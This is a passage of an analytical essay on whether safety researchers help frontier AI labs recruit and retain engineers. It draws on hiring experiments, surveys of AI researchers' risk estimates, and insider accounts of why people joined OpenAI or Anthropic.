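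Refusing the job could prevent harm in that experiment, because no bad advice was sent if nobody took it. In the second experiment, computer-simulated workers took the harmful job if the participants turned it down, so refusing no longer prevented harm. This makes the second experiment closer to the dispute about AI labs. The job was to spread a false claim about gun deaths and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which opposes tighter gun laws. Anyone who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to move less money.

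Someone who cared only about results had good reason to take the harmful job and limit the damage. Safety-minded people often justify joining a lab the same way. Yet the more honest participants were reluctant to do the work, which suggests that they wanted to avoid doing harm themselves. To the researchers' surprise, people who took the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than workers in a matching beneficial job paid to increase the good. The paper offers only tentative explanations for this difference.

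If engineers share this reluctance, some of the most worried will avoid every frontier lab, including one where they could do some good. A safety team might make them less reluctant, because the work would feel less wrong if colleagues were trying to limit the harm. It could also make no difference, or remind them of the danger every day. Schneider and colleagues didn't test this, since no worker in their experiments had a colleague whose job was to reduce the harm.

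Their only evidence about technology companies is an anecdote from a 2019 CNBC report. Facebook reportedly struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

### Staying in the job

The experiments end at hiring or a few days later, so they provide almost no evidence on whether purpose keeps people in a job. In a 2015 study, Bode, Singh and Rogan followed employees for longer, at a management consulting firm that let its consultants work on social projects. Burbano cites the study as evidence that taking part in such projects can improve retention.

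That study was not a randomised trial either. Burbano reports that the better-performing consultants were more likely to take part, and they may have had brighter prospects at the firm and more reason to stay anyway. Consultants who were already planning to leave may also have chosen not to volunteer.

The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be an engineer who spends a few months on a safety project and then returns to her usual team. If engineers like her stayed at the lab longer, it would have a reason to lend more people to the safety team. But these engineers would be staying because of their own safety work, and just sitting near safety researchers might not have the same effect.

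### From data entry to AI labs

The people in these experiments gave up cents, or at most tens of dollars. Suppose an engineer could earn $500,000 a year at a lab with no interest in safety. She would accept $440,000 at a lab that cared about safety if she took the same percentage cut as Burbano's Mechanical Turk workers, and $280,000 if she took the same cut as the Elance freelancers. But there is no particular reason to expect these percentages to carry over. She might value a good employer at a few thousand dollars a year, whatever her salary. Or she might already have so much money that purpose matters more to her than another raise.

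She also has more bargaining power than someone bidding for a data-entry job. If the lab she likes best matches its rivals' offers, she may choose it for its purpose without accepting lower pay. Hedblom and colleagues measured extra applications, which are less valuable to a frontier lab because the engineers it most wants are usually the ones its rivals want too.

Participants in the Zurich experiments knew exactly who would lose out and by how much, whereas engineers disagree about whether building frontier AI is harmful, and many believe it will do enormous good. Those engineers see making models more powerful as the socially responsible work. For them, a lab's promise to cure cancer might be the closest equivalent to the charity message in a job advertisement.

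Repeating these experiments with AI engineers would measure the effect of a lab's purpose, not of its safety staff. A job-choice experiment could separate the two effects. Janger and Nowotny (2013), in *Career choices in academia*, used this method to study how academics weigh salary against other features of a job, such as the balance between teaching and research.

An experiment on AI labs could use two invented job offers from companies with the same leaders, release policies and legal structure. One company would have forty respected safety researchers and the other an equally distinguished robotics group. The offers would have to state the pay, because engineers might otherwise assume that a lab with a famous safety team also pays well. Varying the pay from one engineer to the next would show how much they would give up for the safety team. Engineers would only be stating a preference,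 but a few hundred could fill in the questionnaire in an afternoon, and no lab would have to open its staff records.

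## What surveys of AI researchers say about risk and work

If safety staff attract only engineers who already worry about AI, their effect on recruiting depends on how many engineers worry. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about this, and the main results seem to conflict. In one survey, about half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry.

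These results help show which engineers might care who works on safety at a lab, and how common they might be. They are not direct evidence that safety-focused colleagues or a lab's mission draw engineers to it, because the researchers were giving opinions about AI rather than choosing between jobs.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), reports on a larger survey from the summer of 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a much smaller survey that also tested how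 much people knew about AI safety.

| Survey | Who got an invitation | Answers analysed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 19,874 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 1,580 | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 authors who had posted AI papers online | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% said existential risk, and 10.6% gave the most common answer, malicious use |
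| Field | 1,090 people, mostly authors at one leading conference | 111 | Whether "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |

### How far researchers disagree

Answers varied enormously around the median of 10%. AI Impacts gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. The blogger Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter answered 1% or less. Some people answered 100%. Hanania thinks you can usually trust experts when they agree, but that these numbers show a field that can't agree on anything.

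The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% about a year later. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% a year later. Only 51% of the latest answers were 10% or higher, so a modest number of people answering 10% instead of 5% would be enough to double the median. The increase is therefore poor evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

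AI Impacts also asked what pace of development would make people most optimistic about the next five years. The answers split almost evenly, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more or much more safety research. Even if that group included everyone who chose a slower pace, at least 38% of respondents wanted more safety research without choosing a slowdown.

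That 38% suggests that many people who are happy to see AI advance quickly also want someone to work on making it safe. An engineer like that could enjoy building powerful models and still prefer a lab with a good safety team. But respondents can tick a box in favour of safety research without giving anything up, and some of the 34% who want to go faster might see a large safety team as a nuisance.

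A newer poll is too small to show whether opinion has shifted since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

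### Why 3% and 10% are compatible

People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and the UCL researchers asked for only one thing. When people are asked directly about extinction, they are reminded of the subject and have to give a number they may never have thought about. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still answer "misinformation" to the UCL question, because she sees misinformation every day.

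The same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey, so differences in who answered can't fully explain it. Asked about possible problems over the next 30 years, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 10%.

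The UCL team's method of sorting answers also makes the 3% look smaller than it might. The team used 51 categories, so no worry got a large share, and it counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepted in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is an incomplete measure, since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The three categories add up to 8.4%, but the combined share could be lower because one answer could fall into several. Even 8.4% is a small minority, though it isn't far behind the most common answer.

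Almost a quarter of the UCL answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and labs' safety staff work on some of these problems too. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly might still like having colleagues who stop the model from helping fraudsters.

Researchers can worry about AI without opposing it. Of the UCL respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and co-authors, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. This was the largest of the survey's five groups, and twice the size of the group that was simply positive. If safety-focused colleagues influence anyone's choice of lab, these ambivalent scientists seem the most likely to be influenced, because they have a reason to want to build AI and a reason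 to care how their employer does it.

The open-ended survey question is probably the better guide to how an engineer picks a job at a lab that never mentions catastrophe, because she will weigh whatever comes to mind unprompted. But Anthropic's interviewers bring up safety themselves, so a worry she would not have mentioned on a questionnaire could affect her decision there.

### The wording of the questions

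Other AI Impacts results show how much wording matters. It asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical respondent gave an even chance of this by 2042. It asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the equivalent date was 2098. Every occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should be close. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart, though the different definitions may explain some of it.

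Estimates of the probability of extinction could be just as fragile. Karger and co-authors (2023) told some people about rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that anyone who meant one in a million but felt they had to give a whole-number percentage would have put 0% or 1%, not 5%. And people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of people who hadn't.

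Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025 and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These results can't be compared directly with the less alarming ones from AI Impacts, because a loss of more than $100 billion, well short of an existential risk, was enough to count as catastrophic.

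Even the AI Impacts question combines extinction with other kinds of permanent disaster. Grace acknowledges that it's unclear how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction, and some of their written comments suggest this share was small.

### Knowing the arguments

Field thinks experts disagree so much partly because many have never come across the main ideas in AI safety. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek certain things that help it reach that goal, such as its own survival. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

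People who knew the term were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. There was a bigger gap on whether we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of everyone else.

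Learning the arguments might make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them. Field's sample also included safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his survey. They know the vocabulary and worry about the risks, so their answers alone would produce some correlation.

Field tested one kind of exposure by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who warns about the risks, and another was an ordinary news story that didn't mention catastrophe. The readings made no clear difference to people's views. This is weak evidence against Derek Shiller's lunch argument, but each reading took under five minutes, and a year of lunches with a worried colleague might have more effect.

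Field also reports answers by profession, which are the results closest to the question about labs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry professionals averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. Yet industry professionals disagreed more strongly than safety researchers with the statement that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.14.

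So the industry respondents tended to think the danger was exaggerated, but not to resent the people who work on it. If lab engineers feel the same way, a safety team would rarely put them off a job, but that doesn't mean it would attract them to one. There were also very few of these respondents. Field's percentages for each profession can't come from 111 people, but they fit 86 exactly, which would mean 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers. One or two different answers could have reversed the order of 1.86 and 2.14.

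The finding that 77% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks should also be read cautiously. Since 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, but the overlap shows that agreeing with the first takes little commitment.

### Who answers

Most people who receive these surveys don't respond. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that the response rate was only 15%. She suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

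Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had a less ideological reason for not answering. She doesn't generally respond when strangers email her asking for more work, and she guessed that the survey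 would get more junior people as a result.

Grace has answered most of this. AI Impacts paid people to take part, sent many reminders and described the 2023 survey only as about "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known that it asked about extinction. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that few quit when they reached the alarming questions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they disliked what such research leads to.

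Her best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and in 2023 those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar. They are unlikely to have filled in the survey out of concern about extinction, so a surplus of worried volunteers can't explain the median.

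But this defence also makes the numbers less useful for predicting who joins a lab. A researcher who can barely remember thinking about extinction and then puts its probability at 5% has probably made a quick guess. That guess is unlikely to have influenced where she worked, or to do so in the future.

Self-selection can distort results when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard who answered a version of the AI Impacts question before a public event on AI risk. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later, but choosing to attend probably explains much of the gap.

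The surveys could also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, because those who expected little from AI, or found it frightening, may have chosen another career. AI Impacts found one sign that its 2023 figures might be too low, since researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction risk and were less likely to respond.

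The UCL survey also has weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 answers they analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations, which is roughly the figure Grace uses when she calls their methods weaker than hers. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Both criticisms seem fair. The surveys are most useful together for judging how many engineers might care about a safety team, since they show that worry about AI risk is widespread but rarely researchers' main concern.

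### What work researchers would refuse

Opinions about AI don't reveal what work people would accept or turn down. Two older surveys provide better evidence because they included questions about military work, which had recently caused protests at technology companies. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, particularly logistics. A large majority also wanted the field to prioritize safety research more.

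Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed AI professionals in American industry for a 2020 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. Most respondents felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense, and they were more willing if a project had a humanitarian use.

Both studies are evidence for something like a mission effect, since people cared what the work was for. But they often objected to a particular use rather than to the customer as a whole. If lab engineers think this way, someone who dislikes one project may ask for a transfer long before considering resigning, and a lab could keep her by letting her choose her work. Most of her unease would then not show up in counts of resignations. It's also easier to tell a surveyor that you'd refuse a project than to tell your manager.

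Both surveys are from before ChatGPT, when fewer people had strong feelings about AI companies and the best-paid jobs paid much less. The UCL respondents in 2024 were still unenthusiastic about more government money for military AI and preferred spending on healthcare and education. The survey in which computer science students ranked their job priorities is newer and directly about jobs, but few of those students will have had an offer from a frontier lab.

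### The missing lab engineers

AI Impacts and the UCL team both found people through published papers, so neither survey could reach infrastructure engineers who had never written one. Product engineers are mostly missing for the same reason. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the labs are probably underrepresented in its sample too, because the labs now publish less at the conferences it draws on. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector.

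Researchers in academia and industry seem to differ only modestly, at least on existential risk. Karanam says about 3% of each group named it as their main worry. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of its probability was at least 5% in each group. The UCL respondents who worked in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to worry about hype.

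Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic may still hold different views from the researchers surveyed. "Industry" in these surveys could include banks and small start-ups as well as frontier labs. Who chooses to work at a lab, and whom the lab hires, could easily make its staff more or less worried than the average conference author, and the difference could vary from team to team. Insiders have guessed at their colleagues' views, but a guess from someone on the safety team may mainly reflect the views of the people they work with most closely.

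One survey does go directly to employees of frontier AI labs. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect employees in AI who raise concerns, developed it with Coventry University. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part anonymously, whatever their job. The main part takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. In June 2026 the survey was open, and AIWI had promised to publish a report on the findings.

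AIWI's questions cover whether staff are aware of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from raising them, how the company evaluates them, and which channels exist for disclosing them. The listed topics don't include motives for joining or staying. The answers could still be relevant to retention, because an engineer who believes that management ignores safety concerns may lose faith in the lab's mission. They could also show whether staff take their worries to the safety team, since there is little information about how ordinary engineers use those colleagues.

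Getting honest answers will be difficult. Staff with a grievance are probably more likely to fill in a survey from an employee-protection group, while cautious staff may hesitate over the privacy terms. AIWI promises on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but further down it says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI also says it won't compare or rank the labs, so its report is unlikely to show whether engineers find it easier to raise a concern at Anthropic than at Meta.

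## What insiders and interviewers report

The AIWI survey doesn't cover why lab employees took their jobs, but some employees have explained their reasons in essays, comment threads, podcasts and posts announcing a move, and others have talked to a journalist in private. Most of their reasons concern the technology, the mission or money. A few mention the people they wanted to work with, and even fewer say those people cared about safety.

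### OpenAI in 2022

Jacob Hilton published an essay in 2022, while working at OpenAI, to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the company. He estimated that it had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and 15 on policy. With roughly one alignment researcher for every three capabilities researchers, people there could easily have had the lunches with a worried colleague that Derek Shiller describes. We can't use Glass.ai's 2026 ratio of roughly 28 to one to measure how much has changed since then, because it covers four labs and counts everyone from lawyers to sales staff.

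Hilton also gave his impression of why people had joined, noting that he hadn't surveyed them. He thought only a minority would name existential risk as their top reason, and that more would name reducing risk of some kind or the company's principles. Some employees had started to worry about existential risk only after they arrived.

If people came for the principles, the mission attracted them. OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI that could match people at most tasks.

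The employees who started to worry about AI later may have been influenced by their colleagues, or they may have watched the models improve and drawn their own conclusions. In either case, their worry doesn't mean they wanted to stay at OpenAI.

A list of top reasons is also a poor way to detect the influence of colleagues, because an engineer who came mainly for the research, and partly because she liked the alignment team, would be listed under research. Hilton's account suggests that safety-focused colleagues were rarely the main attraction, but the claim in question is only that they were part of the attraction.

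OpenAI reviewed Hilton's essay before he published it, and one reader complained that it had much the same effect as safetywashing, whatever he had intended. The review is more likely to have kept criticism out than to have added the claim that most staff came for reasons other than preventing extinction, since that claim wouldn't help a company look safe. Another reader pointed out that former employees who had signed non-disparagement agreements couldn't reply with what they knew, so their silence is weak evidence that the essay is accurate.

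One person who replied raised a different problem, but warned that he might be wrong. He believed that OpenAI had once employed a substantial group of people who cared about safety but worked in other roles, many of them in engineering. Dario Amodei then took a good number of engineers and researchers with him when he left to found Anthropic. If that is right, Hilton was describing the company after many of its most safety-minded engineers had left, and his impressions might have been quite different two years earlier.

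### A much bigger OpenAI

OpenAI has since hired so many people that Hilton's colleagues from 2022 are now a small minority. French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch the company's coding agent, Codex, writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that it grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year. By the end of that year, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of the staff.

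Another OpenAI employee, who posts online as leogao, guessed that the "vast majority" of people at the company don't take existential risk from AGI seriously. He added that probably a majority don't really take AGI itself seriously. He was commenting on Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, which explains how decent people can staff a reckless company.

A reader called this insane, given that the heads of the labs keep saying in public that they could cause human extinction, and wondered whether there was a taboo on discussing it at work. leogao didn't think a taboo was needed to explain it. For most people "their job is just a job", he wrote, and he doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. He said people care about money, their families, whether they enjoy the work and whether their coworkers are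 pleasant. The last of these is a kind of colleague effect, but one unrelated to safety.

He also thought that people's views affect who comes and who stays. Many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join OpenAI. Among those who do join, the ones who take the risk most seriously often find the job a great strain, which is a major reason why they quit. Most such departures, he said, happen because people feel sidelined or unhappy. (There is more direct evidence on that in their resignation letters.)

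Another commenter objected that OpenAI hadn't always been like this, and argued that a company filters out worried people if it puts them off applying and makes those already there feel sidelined. On either view, if engineers at OpenAI today don't consider its safety team when choosing where to work, that may be because the people who would have cared about it aren't at the company.

leogao's comments on senior staff are more encouraging for anyone who thinks a safety team could help keep engineers. Quite a few of them, he guessed, are no longer driven by financial gain. Very able people who care mainly about money tend to quit after a few years, either to retire or to found a startup. That would leave a lab's most experienced engineers unusually open to things other than pay. But the motives he listed for them were achieving something great in machine learning, liking to write code, and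 being part of something important. An engineer could satisfy all of those at a lab with no safety team.

Rapid growth may also keep engineers from getting to know their safety-focused colleagues. leogao said OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and that newcomers from Google or Amazon cluster in "little googletowns and amazontowns" with the culture they brought. French-Owen similarly noticed that people in different parts of the company had very different goals, and that those who had been there longest were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for good.

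leogao may not know what thousands of colleagues think. In another post, he says that he isn't speaking for OpenAI's interpretability team, which suggests that he works on it. If so, he probably knows the safety researchers much better than the people who build ChatGPT. He is also more skeptical of anecdotes than most of his readers would be. After surveying people at an AI conference on whether they knew what "AGI" stood for, he calculated that he would need about 400 people in each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points.

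He accepts that people can spot very large differences without statistics. So "vast majority" may be too strong, but he would probably have noticed if half the people he met at work were seriously worried. His guess is also compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% on a questionnaire and never think about it at work.

### Why researchers say they are building it

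The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked lab researchers about their motives more directly. In June 2026, she told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she had been talking with them off the record, for an hour at a time, about AI and what it will do to the world. Some were friends, and others were acquaintances or strangers.

Many of the people Sun spoke to were gloomy about the next few years, and most had no idea what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. The vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers soon, and she said it isn't uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance that it kills everybody at about 10%. Sun said she probably wouldn't build a technology if she believed that about it, so she asked them why they were building AI.

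The more common answer was probably that the world will be far better if AI goes well. On this view, AI will cure all diseases and make goods and services cheap, and people will be able to live off a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). Sun thinks this vision inspires people, who then accept the risks and a painful few years to reach it. An engineer who believes in it might see safety staff as protecting what she is working towards, or as delaying it.

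Sun also found a broad belief that nobody can change the path of technology. On this view, somebody will build superintelligence, so one person's refusal achieves nothing. This argument has been around at OpenAI for years. leogao said people there absolutely do use it to justify their work. A former employee who replied to Hilton in 2022 said many people at the company believed that progress elsewhere would largely determine when risky AI arrived, and that who built it and how mattered more.

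That belief leads some to want to make AI go better from the inside, by building a safer product than a rival would. Anyone who took a job mainly for this reason counts as safety-focused, even if her work is making models more powerful. But her loyalty may be to her own lab's mission, and engineers at every lab can tell themselves that theirs is the careful one. Another commenter on Kovarik's essay found it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies believe this about their own.

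Sun was more troubled by people wanting a financial stake before jobs disappear. People in Silicon Valley joke about a "permanent underclass" who will own no part of the AI companies when machines do most of the work. Sun accepts that the joke is edgy and that most people don't literally believe it, but many young workers have told her they tried to get a lab job specifically because they worried about ending up in that class. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley also told her that about half the students in the friend's cohort decided to graduate early to work at AI labs, and even chose dissertation topics that would help them get in.

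The Berkeley figure is second-hand, and students who leave early for a lab may just want more chips for their research. But if the fear is real, it makes pay harder to interpret. Someone who expects her labour to be worthless in ten years has a reason to prefer shares to salary. If she turns down a higher salary elsewhere to join Anthropic, she may seem to be making a sacrifice for safety when she wants the shares to provide for her children.

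A much smaller group was indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that they didn't. One man at a conference workshop told Sun he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Another said he was a lot more interested in what AIs will do with each other 1,000 years from now than in what happens to humans next year. Sun described such people as prominent and influential in the AI community, but she doesn't think their view is common inside the labs. Colleagues working to keep humans in charge would give anyone who holds that view a reason to go elsewhere.

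She described the first of these motives as more common and the last as less common, and didn't rank the ones in between. The motives would be hard to count, since one person can hold several. Sun imagined a worried employee at Anthropic who thinks that if her company drops out of the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google will carry on, and that by staying she can at least help build something safer. The employee also thinks the disruption is coming regardless, so she might as well own a share of what comes next.

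Sun's list doesn't include colleagues of any kind, but that is weak evidence that they don't matter. She asked people how they could build something they thought might kill everybody, so they gave her justifications, and people are unlikely to justify that by saying they like the people on another team. The question also encourages flattering answers, because someone who came for the money can say, and perhaps sincerely believe, that she is there to cure disease.

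Speaking off the record probably made people more candid, especially about money. It also means that nobody else can check what they said, how many there were, or which labs they came from. Some were Sun's friends, and friends of a writer on AI culture may think about these questions more than most engineers do.

Sun did describe how status affects career choices, which may be closer to how a colleague effect would work. Among startup founders and investors, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down. She thinks this discourages impressionable young people from going into safety, because caution looks timid and founding a company that promises to automate all human labour is admired. The stigma is weaker at the labs, because many of the supposed doomers work there. An engineer from the startup world might therefore think less of a lab at first for its safety team,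 then change her mind after working with its members, though Sun didn't describe a case of this.

### What engineers say when they change jobs

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, comes closest of any engineer to naming safety-minded colleagues as a draw. He joined the company in September 2024, according to Platformer. In 2025 he left for Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, and came back after two weeks. He explained why on Lenny's Podcast, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed.

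Cherny went to Cursor because he admired its product and team, and he still thinks the team is awesome. But as soon as he got there, he began to miss Anthropic's mission, which he said was also what first drew him to Anthropic. He said the mission is "all about safety", and that if you stop someone in the hallway at Anthropic and ask why they are there, they will always say safety. He needs that mission to be happy, and building a really cool product didn't replace it.

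This is better evidence than most announcements because the same engineer tried two employers within weeks of each other. Both had talented people and were building AI tools for programmers, so neither talent nor interesting work easily explains why he went back. But he was also returning to a product he had created, and perhaps to better terms. He says the mission attracted him, and he mentions his colleagues as people who share it. His account therefore suggests that the mission drew him back and, at most, that his colleagues did too, in a way that can't be separated from the mission.

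Probably not everyone at Anthropic who claims to be there for safety means it, since the company's culture interviews select for people who know the right answer. The word "safety" may also cover a lot of different work. Cherny said Claude Code mattered to Anthropic because of safety, and he described teaching models to code, then to use tools and then to operate computers as part of how the company builds safe AI. Someone who only made models better at those three things could honestly tell Cherny she was there for safety.

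Max Schwarzer, who was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left for Anthropic in March 2026, put more emphasis on colleagues when explaining his move. exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes his announcement, in which he said that many of the people he most trusted and respected had joined Anthropic over the previous couple of years, and that he looked forward to supporting his friends there. He also wanted to get back into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

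Labs use reinforcement learning heavily to make models more capable, so he looks like a capabilities researcher who followed his colleagues. He didn't call them safety-focused in that passage, and people trust their friends for many reasons. But if some of those friends had moved because they were worried about safety, their worries would have indirectly helped bring him to Anthropic, even if he didn't share them. A lab could gain many engineers this way who wouldn't mention safety when asked why they came.

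When John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he would be working "alongside people deeply engaged" with the topics that interested him most, and he named alignment first. He added that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. Schulman moved in order to focus on alignment himself, so his case fits the sorting explanation, in which safety-minded researchers join others like them. He had left those colleagues by February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on his move to a startup founded by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer.

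Other well-known recruits have talked about the work itself. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said the next few years at the frontier of large language models would be "especially formative" and that he was eager to get back to research. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. That job might attract an engineer who wanted to be near the centre of the field, but probably not one who worried about the pace of AI.

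After leaving OpenAI, when he no longer needed to please a manager, French-Owen wrote an unusually plain account of joining it. He had founded a company before and was apprehensive about having a boss. His colleagues were part of the draw because he wanted to work with and learn from amazing people. He also wanted to learn how labs train models and where the technology was heading, and to launch a great product.

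He wrote that safety was more of a priority inside the lab than outsiders might guess, and that many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. But he doesn't mention safety among his reasons for going or for possibly returning one day. He thought the quality of the work might draw him back. He advises founders whose startups are going nowhere to join one of the big labs, and says that working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be an eye-opening experience. He doesn't single out one of the three, as he presumably would if he chose between labs by their safety teams.

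None of these people is a typical engineer, and most are famous in the field. An infrastructure engineer who joins for the salary has little reason to post about it. These people also all worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have talked about safety since they were founded, so their reasons may not apply to engineers at Meta or xAI.

People announcing a new job also have reason to praise both their old and new colleagues, since they want to get on with the new ones without insulting the old. Some let their employers read the announcement first. Joe Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, shared his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* with the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. He says he speaks only for himself, and he may have changed nothing at their request, but knowing that a new employer will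 read a draft can affect what a writer puts in it.

Safety researchers could influence other engineers' decisions by telling them what a lab is like. Nick Joseph, who left OpenAI with Anthropic's founders, was managing more than 40 people as Anthropic's head of training when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in May 2024. He recommended that anyone considering capabilities work at a lab ask its safety team, and safety researchers outside the company, whether they think the job is a good thing to do. An engineer who followed that advice could turn down an offer because of a single conversation. She would be relying on the lab's safety researchers to be frank about their employer with a stranger who they know might soon be a colleague.

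## What job moves and pay offers show

Changing employers or turning down a very large pay offer is better evidence of an engineer's motives than her own explanation of them. The best-known figures on job moves favour Anthropic, and Amodei credits the company's mission for its success in keeping people. But the figures compare whole companies, so even if they support his explanation, they don't show whether safety-focused colleagues made any difference.

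### Who stays for two years

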